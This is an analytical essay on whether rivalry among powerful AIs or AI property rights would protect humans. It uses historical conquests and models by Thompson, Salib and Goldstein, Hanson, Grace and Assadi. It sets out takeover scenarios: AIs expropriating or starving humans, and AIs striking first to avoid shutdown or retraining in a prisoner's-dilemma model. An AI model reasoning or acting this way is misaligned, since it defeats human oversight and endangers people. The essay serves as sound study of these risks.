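Her explanation is a commitment problem. Even if Russia and Prussia would both be content for Poland to stay independent, Russia has to worry that Prussia will march in, gain Polish taxes and soldiers, and move its army closer to Moscow. Prussia has the same worry about Russia. Each can promise to stay out, but neither can guarantee that it will keep the promise next year, so each has a reason to move first. Rivals can also settle the matter by dividing the country, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with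 Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until none of it was left.

In this account, the rivalry itself causes the harm. A buffer state can suffer even if neither neighbour dislikes it or much wants its land, as long as each wants to keep the other from having it.

Later researchers have argued about why buffer states die. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute also predicts the death of a state, so buffers may die because neighbours quarrel over land. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tested both ideas on a wider set of cases, including groups that governed territory without diplomatic recognition. It found strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous and none that territorial disputes explain the danger. It also found that buffers lost a larger share of their wars than non-buffers did.

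These results count against the idea that rivalry protects weaker states, but less heavily than they seem. They compare states caught between rivals with other states, many of which had no powerful neighbour and so were safer than a state with one. A country like Siam may have been in more danger than Portugal, but in less danger than it would have faced from Britain alone.

Being useful to the rivals does not make a buffer safe either. In *Buffer zones*, Menon and Snyder examine when buffers stabilise a region. Stability is a good measure of success for the great powers on either side, but the people living in the buffer may judge success differently. Siam helped to keep Britain and France apart, but lost several provinces in the process.

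Half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, but violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal's *State Death* credits a norm against conquest that the United States imposed on the rest of the world, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences change. The Soviet Union was a serious rival for most of that time, so one could argue that rivalry deserves some of the credit. But if Fazal is right, small states owed most of their safety to one very strong power that objected to conquest. AIs might keep a similar norm, but it would cover humans only if somebody wanted it to.

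### How much the conquerors took

Guive Assadi reads the history of conquest more hopefully. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, and he thinks AIs with property of their own would be reluctant to rob humans. Critics such as Kokotajlo often point out that advanced societies have killed and robbed less advanced ones. Assadi replies in *The case for AI property rights* that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left.

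AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* gives more examples. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because people already agreed on who the king was, which made Mexico easier to govern. The city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the farmers would pay better.

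These examples show that conquest does not always bring total expropriation. But they are weak evidence that rivalry protects weaker peoples, because in each case the conqueror was a single power that found its new subjects useful. Hyderabad, the richest of the Indian states that kept their rulers, had once played Britain off against France and employed an army under French officers. Its ruler disbanded that force in 1798, accepted British protection, and kept his throne as a loyal ally of the winner.

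The examples also tend to concern elites. An Aztec princess with a Spanish title lived in a country where disease, war and forced labour killed most of the population within a century. If AIs treated humans the way Spain treated the Aztecs, a few humans might keep estates while most lost nearly everything.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that conquerors often enslaved people even when they left them some land. His example was the Romans, who enslaved people in towns that refused to surrender. Assadi thought this was unusual even for Rome, which never took most of the land in Gaul or enslaved most of the people there.

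Assadi's hardest case is the Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to switch from hunting to modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could take the rest. The Cherokee took up the plough, as he asked, and adopted a government modelled on the American one. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia. But settlers kept moving onto their land, and President Andrew Jackson backed the settlers. In 1838, the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and by a common estimate, about 4,000 died.

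Assadi regards this as a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Tribes farther west learned that American treaties were worthless, and the United States suffered for it in later wars. He argues that Jackson's mistake is poor evidence of what AIs would do, since the usual case for AI risk assumes that they will act rationally.

But it was not folly for Georgia's settlers, who got farms while other people paid for most of the wars. One of several rival AIs could be in the same position, keeping whatever it took from humans while all the AIs shared the harm from the lost trust.

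Filan also worried that once one AI had taken human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Suppose that each AI has a 0.5% chance of ever taking it. If the chances are independent, then with 100 AIs there is a 39% chance that at least one does, because 0.995^100 is about 0.61. Adding rivals would make people less safe unless the rivals also stopped one another. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed its settlers. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president.

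Filan also asked about partial losses. Assadi agreed that Jefferson's plan involved a "semi-coerced sale" and called it economically rational, though he did not claim it was just. So the Cherokee would have lost most of their land even under the policy he presents as the sensible alternative. Rational AIs might likewise leave humans with only a fraction of their property.

Assadi accepts that taking everything may have been rational in one case, the colonisation of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he believes that its small population gradually lost many technologies. British colonists killed many of the people in a brief war and shipped most of the survivors to a smaller island, where the majority died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from those who lived through this period, but their ancestors lost the whole country.

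Assadi explains this by the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared property system. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is overstated. In the early 1830s, the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded most of the remaining groups to surrender, so they could negotiate, though by then they had little to bargain with.

Britain settled Tasmania in 1803 partly to stop France from claiming it. The French then stayed away, so the Tasmanians never had a second power to turn to. Filan pointed out that the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become as wide at some point as the gap between the British and the Tasmanians. Assadi agreed, but expected AIs and humans to have shared a property system for a long time by then. But the Cherokee had spent decades adapting to the American system before soldiers came to remove them.

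### What the survivors had

The peoples who fared best usually had something a rival wanted. The Haudenosaunee had warriors and furs, and Siam served as a buffer between two armies. Others, such as Ethiopia, could inflict heavy losses on an attacker. A third group had institutions that the stronger side recognised, such as a royal title or a government that could sign a treaty. Institutions alone seem to have been the weakest protection, since the Cherokee had a constitution and a favourable Supreme Court ruling but were still forced off their land.

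Rivalry mainly increased the value of what a people already had. A house seller gets a better price with two eager buyers than with one, but a second buyer doesn't help if neither wants the house. Rivalry also made some possessions dangerous to own, as with Poland's land.

The value of being able to fight back is harder to judge. Fazal found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, found none, even when he counted unrecognised governments that controlled territory as states. He also found that states which won their conflicts did not last longer. Perhaps strong states get into more dangerous fights, or perhaps a defender only needs to make conquest more trouble than it is worth. Ethiopia was much poorer than Italy, but it could field a large army close to home, while Italy had to ship its soldiers in.

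### Empires and AIs

All these conquerors were human, so their record is a poor guide to AI. Spain needed Mexican farmers and miners because Spaniards could not do all the work themselves, and the Mongols needed somebody to tax. A defeated people could offer labour about as good as the conqueror's own, but humans could not do that once robots had taken over their work. In that respect, the historical cases may give too hopeful a picture.

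Weaker peoples could also learn to use the stronger powers' tools. Menelik's soldiers could fire an Italian rifle as well as an Italian could, and the Cherokee soon printed their own newspaper. But humans may not be able to use a powerful AI's best weapons or plans without another AI's help, and would then depend on that AI's goodwill.

In other ways, these cases may be too pessimistic a guide to AI. Epidemics did much of the killing in the Americas, often before anyone had a chance to bargain. Nothing about AI makes an accidental epidemic likely, though that doesn't rule out a deliberate one. Native Americans also had no say in what Europeans wanted, whereas the people who build AIs have some say in what AIs want. Wars between AIs might even consist largely of hacking and end in a quick surrender, with little damage to farms. But they might also be far more destructive than the fighting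 in the African parks.

The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember the Cherokee and Siam because their stories are dramatic, but many peoples who disappeared left no record of which rivals they had tried to play against each other. A count of recognised states misses most of them. Lemke's wider definition includes some but still leaves out peoples who never had anything like a state.

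How fast the rivals change could matter more than any of this. The Haudenosaunee had two generations to learn what Britain and France each wanted and to adjust when it changed. Powerful AIs might change their plans and alliances within days, so people trying to play them off against each other could offer help to an AI that no longer needs it.

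## Whether humans would have anything to offer a rival

Most peoples who did well between empires had something an empire wanted. An economist can make a similar case for humans among powerful AIs. If several AIs want what people produce, and people can leave an AI that robs them for one that takes less, each AI has to treat people tolerably or lose them. In a town with two factories, workers cheated by one owner can go and work for the other, so both owners have a reason to treat workers tolerably even if they don't like them.

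This gives each AI a selfish reason to care what happens to people, which most arguments that rivalry would protect humans don't provide. But it works only if people can leave and they produce something the AIs can't get more easily without them.

### Competing for people who can leave

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, turns this reasoning into a simple model. He imagines an AI that maximizes paperclip production and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. The AI buys the zinc as long as human governments are strong enough to fine it or cut its electricity, unless punishing it would harm people more than the theft would.

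Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and that equally strong AIs control the nearby areas. Each can rob the humans in its own area but not the other AIs. Every year, the local AI can buy zinc, steal all of it or "skim" a smaller share. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area. The AI never buys, because skimming pays better, but it may hold back from stealing everything to keep that production in its area. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by offering to take less.

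Whether the AI holds back depends on its patience. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. It skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose theft would bring in 100 tonnes of zinc at once and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, while skimming would bring in 30 tonnes every year. The AI then skims only if δ is at least 70/90, which means next year's zinc must be worth at least 78% as much to it as this year's.

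In practice, leaving could be hard. A miner, unlike a surgeon, depends on a local resource that she can't take to another AI's territory. The local AI could also close the border. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and an AI that can defy every human government could presumably stop people from leaving too. Some rival also has to be willing to take less. Thompson suggests that one might do so because it is kinder or has less use for zinc, but an AI that doesn't need much zinc has little reason to compete for miners.

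The rivals could also agree not to compete. After the Black Death killed perhaps half the people of England, landlords began outbidding one another for workers, and in 1351 Parliament ordered wages back to their old level. Wages rose anyway over the following decades, partly because many landlords quietly paid more than the law allowed. This gives the economic reply some support, but England had thousands of landlords, and ten AIs would find it easier to notice which of them broke the agreement.

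### People who cannot leave

Thompson next supposes that people cannot escape. The AI can take whatever it likes, but if it takes everything, people have no reason to mine more than they must. An AI that expects to rule for a long time therefore taxes them but leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. Thompson borrows this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator may rob his subjects less thoroughly than a passing bandit.

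The AI taxes rather than steals under the same condition as before. In Thompson's payoffs, people lose as much to a patient monopolist as to a patient AI with rivals. Being able to leave helps them only if the AI is impatient. In that case, they lose everything once and a smaller amount each year afterwards, while people who can't leave keep losing everything.

Thompson expects AIs to be very patient, since software has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. If he is right, rivalry doesn't help people in his model, because a single AI would treat them just as well. In a more detailed model, competition might reduce the AI's share, as it reduces prices, but his model doesn't include this effect.

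Rivalry could even make an AI less patient. Suppose the AI in the zinc example sees a 25% chance each year that a rival will drive it out. Even if it cares about the future as much as the present, next year's zinc is worth no more than 75% of this year's, which is below the 78% needed to make skimming worthwhile. So it strips the mines now. Without that threat, it might have taxed the same people for centuries.

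Thompson also warns AI designers that a powerful AI that cared only about the short term would have no reason to leave people the means to work next year. Some researchers want to build such AIs because they expect them to be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown.

Even a patient AI might enslave people. Thompson accepts this but argues that a rational slave owner would provide food, health care and education wherever these raised output. Human slave owners had the same incentive, yet on many Caribbean sugar plantations they worked people to death and bought replacements because that was cheaper. An AI that could replace workers with robots might make the same calculation. If it looked after its slaves instead, they would survive but have no property and no say in the rules.

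### Refusing to produce

Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans and so has no reason to protect their future output. His example is a world with many AIs, each with a weak claim to the zinc that humans hold. A lasting rivalry could easily look like this.

People still have some protection, because an AI can't steal what they haven't made yet. If people mine a large pile of zinc, the AI will take it, so they mine only what they need. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance, and it will if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. An impatient AI leaves people alone because they have too little to be worth robbing.

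| Situation | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can move to a rival AI | It takes a moderate share every year | It takes everything once, and people then lose a smaller amount each year |
| People cannot leave | It takes the same moderate share every year | It takes everything, year after year |
| The AI has one chance to take | It pays in advance and people deliver | It ignores people, who produce only enough to live on |

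If the AI is patient, Thompson's payoffs are best for people in the last case, where they earn as much from their zinc as they did when governments could still punish theft. This contradicts his claim that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next.

That result is too optimistic, because the AI in the model cannot force people to work. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Slave traders had already taken millions of people from that region, so raiders there knew they could seize the people who produced goods as well as the goods themselves.

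The AI in the model can't run the mine itself either. If people stop digging, the zinc stays in the ground, whereas a real AI might send in robots. Thompson answers that an AI's computing power may be worth so much more in other uses, such as designing nanomachines, that the AI gains more by leaving the mining to people. His argument from human output depends on this appeal to comparative advantage.

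He also says that an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to rob them, but might harm them in passing, for instance by polluting the air. People could then pay it to stop, if the two sides could define and enforce a deal cheaply enough. The worse the harm, the harder people would try to find a way to pay. But an AI that truly needs nothing from humans would have no use for their payment, however much they wanted to pay. And an AI that doesn't need human workers could still want the land people live on.

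### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a more evenly matched contest, in which humans and AIs could each destroy the other. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that its aims differ from his own will want to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Humans who see that coming have a reason to strike even sooner. The payoffs are illustrative:

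| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs hold back | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 more if the humans attack too and 2,000 more if they don't, and the same goes for the humans. So both sides attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked.

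A peace treaty would not help, because the victims of a successful attack would have no court left to complain to. Humans also cannot safely rely on a promise never to delete an AI that obeys them. They would give something up by keeping the promise, so AIs have reason to doubt that it will last. Humans may not even be able to make the promise generous enough. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to make obedience better than fighting. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

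Salib and Goldstein propose many small deals between humans and AIs. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In their model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. A party that took the goods and gave nothing in return would get 5 if there were no court, but only 2 after a lawsuit, so both sides keep their word. A surprise attack is worth 5,000, but a war can happen only once. Deals can continue indefinitely, and 1,667 of them are worth more than the attack. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that others couldn't take what they had earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them.

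This again depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if future deals count for less than present ones, even endless trade may not be enough. An endless series of deals worth 3 each adds up to 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about a fifth a year would do better to attack. The numbers are arbitrary, and with bigger deals a less patient AI would still prefer trade, but an AI that feared its rivals could well be too impatient.

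Even if both sides are patient enough, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. If both sides can see that humans will soon have nothing left to sell, they can foresee a war at that point and have a reason to start it now. Salib said in his AXRP interview that, for peace to last, it must not be obvious that humans will stop being useful. Filan asked whether that meant we shouldn't look into the question.

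Salib gave Guatemala as an example of trade beating conquest. He said that the United States could seize its natural resources without meeting serious military resistance, but prefers to buy its coffee because taking things by force is costly. In 1954, however, the CIA organised a coup against Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform had hurt an American fruit company and whom the US government suspected of communist sympathies. Guatemala's coffee exports had not protected its government, and the rivalry between the superpowers had put it in more danger.

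Trade might also leave humans with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AIs were instead 99% likely to win and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting, and humans could bargain for at most about 2%. In a vastly richer world, 2% could still be a fortune, but the bargain lasts only as long as AIs expect war to leave them worse off than peace. Salib and Goldstein write that if AIs are so strong that they have nothing to lose by attacking and nothing to gain from trade, humans die whether or not AIs have rights.

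### More than one AI

Like many models of war between countries, this one treats each side as a single player, so it doesn't directly address rivalry among AIs. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption by suggesting that the first human-level AI might have no rivals. Its copies could act together, and its success might discourage investment in others. Salib told Filan that the model was very simple and that he would like game theorists to develop it further.

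An AI that spares humans so that it can trade with them loses that trade if a second AI robs them first, so a rival could give it less reason to spare them. Soviet whalers reasoned similarly that other fleets would catch any whales they spared. But an AI that profits from trading with humans also has a reason to defend them, as it would defend its own factories. It might do so only while defending them took fewer resources than replacing them.

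In the AXRP interview, Salib pointed out one way rivalry could give humans something to offer. An AI may have more to fear from a newer, more capable AI than from people, because the two would probably compete for the same scarce inputs, such as chips. The first powerful AIs might therefore want humans to stop building better ones. Besides deliberately setting AIs against one another, humans could then bargain with their control over which AIs are built next. They would lose that bargaining power once AIs could build successors without human help.

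Filan also suggested that the proxy wars of the Cold War might have shown each superpower how a direct war would go, and asked whether humans and AIs should hold small contests for the same purpose. Salib said he hadn't thought much about it, but explained that uncertainty alone does not cause wars. If both sides put the odds at 60 to 40, they can settle on that basis, but if each believes it is stronger, they may need a small fight to find out who is right. He left the details to a draft paper by Goldstein and agreed with Filan that good tests of what AIs can do would serve much the same purpose with less tension.

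If rival AIs fought proxy wars, people might live where the fighting took place. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but millions of people died in their proxy wars in Korea and Vietnam.

### Better at everything, but still hiring

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle called comparative advantage. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer would give up $500 of legal work to do the return herself, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

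An AI could be in the lawyer's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that cares only about finding prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has more to find, and any chip it uses to steer a maintenance robot is unavailable for that search. It may therefore pay people to look after its servers, even though it could do the job better. It could pay them with something it can produce with little computing power, such as the formula for a vaccine. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing anything else, so a more capable AI may have even more reason to hire people.

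Human labor is useful to an AI only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. People need energy but not advanced chips. If the AI is short of energy, it saves energy by doing the work itself, and its best plan, according to Salib and Goldstein, is to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a stronger AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and run short of chips instead. It might also find a cheaper way to make chips.

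Filan also objected, and Salib agreed, that comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is possible, but not that people can live on what they earn. If a robot can do a day's work for 50 cents' worth of electricity, no AI will pay a person more than 50 cents for the same work, and a day's food costs more than that. Competing AIs would bid up wages only if workers were scarce. With billions of people looking for a limited number of jobs, Salib said, pay could fall almost to zero and people would die. Filan thought that although humans can understand far more than ants can, explaining a job to a person might still take an AI more effort than doing it.

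### One field

Suppose a woman owns a field on which she grows 1 tonne of grain a year, and machines run by an AI could grow 100 tonnes there. If machines are scarce and could earn the equivalent of 150 tonnes by making chips, the AI would lose 50 tonnes by sending them to her field. The AI does better to leave her there and buy whatever grain she wants to sell. Comparative advantage protects her, even though the machines are 100 times as productive as she is at growing grain.

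Then machines become plentiful, and building and running enough of them to farm her field takes only 5 tonnes a year. The field is now worth 95 tonnes a year to the AI. If her ownership is secure, she is much better off, because she can rent out the field for 40 tonnes and stop working, and the AI still keeps 55. If two rival AIs want the field, they may bid the rent up to nearly 95. But the rent is for her land, and her labour is no longer worth anything to them.

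If her ownership is not secure, the AI compares the rent with the cost of taking the field. Suppose driving her off and guarding the land would cost 3 tonnes a year. The AI would clear 92 tonnes by taking it, so it would not pay more than 3 tonnes in rent. If taking the field cost almost nothing, she could expect almost no rent. A second AI wouldn't help her much here, because each would have a reason to take the field before the other did.

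She would be safer if she had a skill the machines lacked and could grow 120 tonnes herself. The AI would then lose output by getting rid of her, so it would have a reason to keep her on the land, though it might still tax her heavily or force her to work.

Being useful therefore protects people only while they produce more than AIs could get by using the same resources without them, net of the cost of the machines. After that, people are safe only if something else protects their ownership, such as AIs treating property as a focal point even when the owners no longer work.

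## Why AIs might keep human property safe to protect their own

In 2009, Hanson suggested that humans could live among powerful AIs as retirees live in a foreign country, protected by laws that the residents keep for their own sake. When he asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted in the future, most wanted weak, stupid ones that people could easily kill. He thought this was like choosing a country to live in because its people are short and sickly. Someone who moves abroad to work should want capable, law-abiding neighbours who value her skills, but a retiree can stop worrying about her skills. Humans would be in the retiree's position once AIs did everything better, and would need AIs to respect their property but not to share their values.

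If this is right, humans could be safe even after AIs stopped wanting their labour, which Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on.

### Why nobody robs the retirees

Hanson's main condition is that AIs use the same law among themselves as with humans. If humans had a separate law, AIs could drop it without putting their own property at risk. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) adds that humans and AIs should live mixed together, so that many natural alliances include both. He accepted that rich AIs might outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but thought modest savings could support many descendants as long as property stayed secure.

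In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied to readers who expected robots to exterminate people. He pointed out that society could already kill everyone over 100, or all its retirees, and save a lot of money. Organising such a killing would be expensive, though, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. The first success would also make the next one easier, and everyone would wonder who was next. A group with friends and business partners everywhere would hear about the plan early, suggest a different victim and fight back.

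Hanson had made the same point in 1994 about uploads (software copies of human minds). He asked why short people don't rise up and kill tall people, and answered that it is partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of short people's best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners, so he warned against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property.

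In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later proposed that courts consistently enforce retirement and bequest contracts, including contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. If enough of the economy came to depend on such contracts, later generations would be afraid to start breaking them.

One reader commented that the law protects only what is legally property. He imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy their own. He also thought hyperinflation could wipe out people's old savings. In both cases, humans would lose a great deal without any theft.

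The example of retirees could also overstate how much protection the law gives. Retirees have grandchildren, many of them vote, and most younger people expect to be old one day, so retirees' safety may owe more to affection and self-interest than to law.

### A majority that sides with the victim

Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AIs much stronger than people, but she partly changed her mind after working out why law restrains strong people now.

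Grace noticed that the reasoning about the woman's field, when applied to AI, covers only one AI dealing with one person. In that case, it seems that the AI should take property whenever it would gain more than by leaving the owner in place. Where there are many agents and no law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and the constant fighting harms everyone. Under law, a very large group avoids this by committing in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so that anyone who attacks a weak owner has to face the whole group.

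Two things keep the group together, and neither depends on human kindness. First, someone who wants to loot a minority has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plot, and those who listen without reporting it risk punishment too. Second, if the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just shown how easily a majority can rob a minority, and many of them could be in the next minority.

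On this account, humans' weakness doesn't matter much if there are enough strong agents to make a plot among them hard to organise. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten equally strong AIs, that a plot needs a majority of six, and that each AI approached has a 20% chance of reporting the plotter. The plotter needs five recruits, and the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With 1,000 AIs, it needs 500 recruits, and the chance is practically zero. If Kokotajlo is right that about ten minds would decide almost everything, Grace's first reason would be fairly weak.

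Plotters also don't need to recruit in secret if everyone expects everyone else to join. Grace thought a clear division between two groups would create that expectation, and would also make the looting look like a special case that didn't threaten anyone else. She hoped there would be a wide range of AIs and of human-machine mixtures, which would make the division less clear. If it stayed clear, AIs might settle on a property system that left humans out.

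Grace saw that the safety of old or left-handed people proves little about law, since most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway. Better evidence would come from groups the majority would happily rob, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that these groups usually do worse than others but much better than they would without law, though she hadn't looked into it extensively. The dead do surprisingly well, since courts enforce their wills even though the dead can neither work nor fight, but they have living heirs who want the money. Hated minorities are the closest match to humans among indifferent AIs, and governments have often robbed them while leaving the majority's property alone.

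### Alaska and War Communism

In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi argues that property is a focal point, meaning that each AI respects ownership because it expects the others to. An AI doesn't have to like, fear or trade with the owners. On his account, AIs would therefore respect human property even if humans produced nothing and lived entirely on rent and dividends.

Assadi's first example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards. People who fear that the government will take their restaurant next year don't repair the roof, and soon there is less for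 anyone to buy.

His other example is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. Lenin reportedly predicted that Russia would become the greatest state in the world within six months. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output instead fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Within a few years, Lenin gave up on abolishing property.

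Some of that collapse was due to the civil war going on at the same time. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who did the work, and peasants who expected to lose their grain had little reason to sow it. If AIs robbed humans who did no work, output would not fall for that reason. Any damage would have to come from AIs losing confidence that their own property was safe.

Filan pressed this objection in the interview. He thought AIs could protect only those who do useful work, a rule that a working AI would have no reason to fear. Assadi replied that the AI won't always be working. He imagined three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. The A models do useful work now, but better models will eventually replace them, leaving them with savings and no job, as humans would be. A rule that lets the strong take property from those who don't do useful work would therefore harm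 any AI that expects to be replaced.

The very best AIs might never become obsolete, but Assadi thought they might still hold back from taking human property because they employ weaker AIs, which could strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan answered that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't turn it into copies of themselves. Assadi replied that weak AIs facing death could wreck their data centre first. He also expected that small models would always do some simple, repetitive jobs more cheaply than large ones, so the winners would have to build new small models anyway.

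Filan's best counterexample was how people treat pigs. If fear of being next protects the weak, people who expect powerful AIs should treat pigs well, in the hope that AIs will follow their example. Filan thought that vegetarians were more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi said that most people have never thought about the matter, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it most, so their diets are modest evidence that fear of a distant successor doesn't change behaviour very much. The comparison with property is limited, though, because pigs don't own any, so slaughtering them doesn't make anyone's savings less safe.

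### How much humans could safely own

Hanson said that robbing a group is profitable only if the group is large enough. A small calculation with invented numbers can show what this means for humans.

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs take the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, which multiplies each AI's wealth by 1/(1 − h). But each AI then faces an added chance p of losing everything in a later round of looting. It also loses a fraction d of its wealth because frightened AIs work and invest less. If it cares only about its expected wealth, it joins in when

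(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − h.

When p and d are both 5%, the left side is 0.9025, so a human share is safe up to about 9.75%. The table uses the example of an AI that starts with 100 units of wealth.

| Human share of all wealth | AI's wealth after the division | Expected wealth after risk and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105.3 | 95.0 |
| 9.75% | 110.8 | 100.0 |
| 20% | 125.0 | 112.8 |
| 50% | 200.0 | 180.5 |
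| 90% | 1,000.0 | 902.5 |

Alaska is an easy case by this measure. Its $1 trillion is well under 1% of American wealth, so even a 1% chance of being next would deter the other states from seizing it. Humans, by contrast, own practically everything today. To protect a human share of 50%, p and d would each have to be about 29%, and to protect a share of 90%, about 68%. A collapse as bad as Russia's, with d at 80%, would by itself protect a share of up to 80%, but robbing idle owners might do far less damage.

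In the illustration, people become safer as their share of property shrinks, so the argument offers them the least protection while they still own most things. Until their share had fallen a long way, they would need some other protection, such as being useful, being able to switch the AIs off, or having an AI that cared about them. Assadi expects that AIs will eventually own most property, whatever people do, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest the money.

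The calculation also shows why Assadi wants AIs to have property rights. AIs with savings have something to lose if robbing humans damages the economy. If AIs own nothing, h is 1 and the right side of the inequality is zero, so they gain from robbing humans even if the looting ruins most of the economy.

However, the AIs might not share the stolen property so evenly. Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth, and a few AIs that own 20% between them take it all. Their wealth grows by a quarter, and after the same risk and disruption they are still about 13% better off. The remaining AIs, which own 75%, gain nothing and suffer the same risk and disruption, so they have a reason to stop the theft, and rivalry gives humans some protection. But on these figures, each bystander would lose only 9.75% of its wealth, and it won't fight a war that would cost it more than that.

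The leading AIs may also be less likely than the others to be next. If p is only 0.5% for one of them and d is still 5%, it gains from an even division whenever humans own more than about 5.5%. A risk-averse AI would want a larger prize, and any losses it expected from fighting humans would also help protect them.

### Whether AIs would come to depend on property

The argument works only if there are several AIs. A single AI that could kill everyone and build whatever it needed would have no other AIs to alarm, and Assadi accepts that it would have no practical reason not to steal everything. He also assumes that AIs will keep improving, that AIs of many levels of ability will exist at the same time, and that AIs will gain power slowly, inside the human economy. They would then rely on bank accounts, contracts and shares long before they could do without people.

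Assadi expects this slow integration because AIs are good at different things from people. As he saw it at the start of 2026, AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight, which a person that good at mathematics could almost certainly do. They also struggled with online shopping, had no robot hands, and could not yet fully replace a junior programmer. If AIs stay this uneven, AIs and people should need each other for a long time.

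The examples that involve only a screen quickly became outdated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's programming ability by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-5 managed three-hour tasks in August 2025, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. In an interview published that month, Assadi had mentioned ten-hour tasks as a future milestone.

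Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. The extra code may not be proportionally useful, and Anthropic says that its AIs can't yet design and develop their own successors without people. But a junior programmer is no longer a good example of someone AIs can't replace. Assadi's list also includes changing a light bulb, and programming tests are weak evidence of whether an AI can do that, so the long period of mutual need may now depend mostly on physical work.

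### Assadi's estimate and the newer evidence

Integration could also be short-lived if AIs improve themselves. Assadi estimates a 5–10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without more chips.

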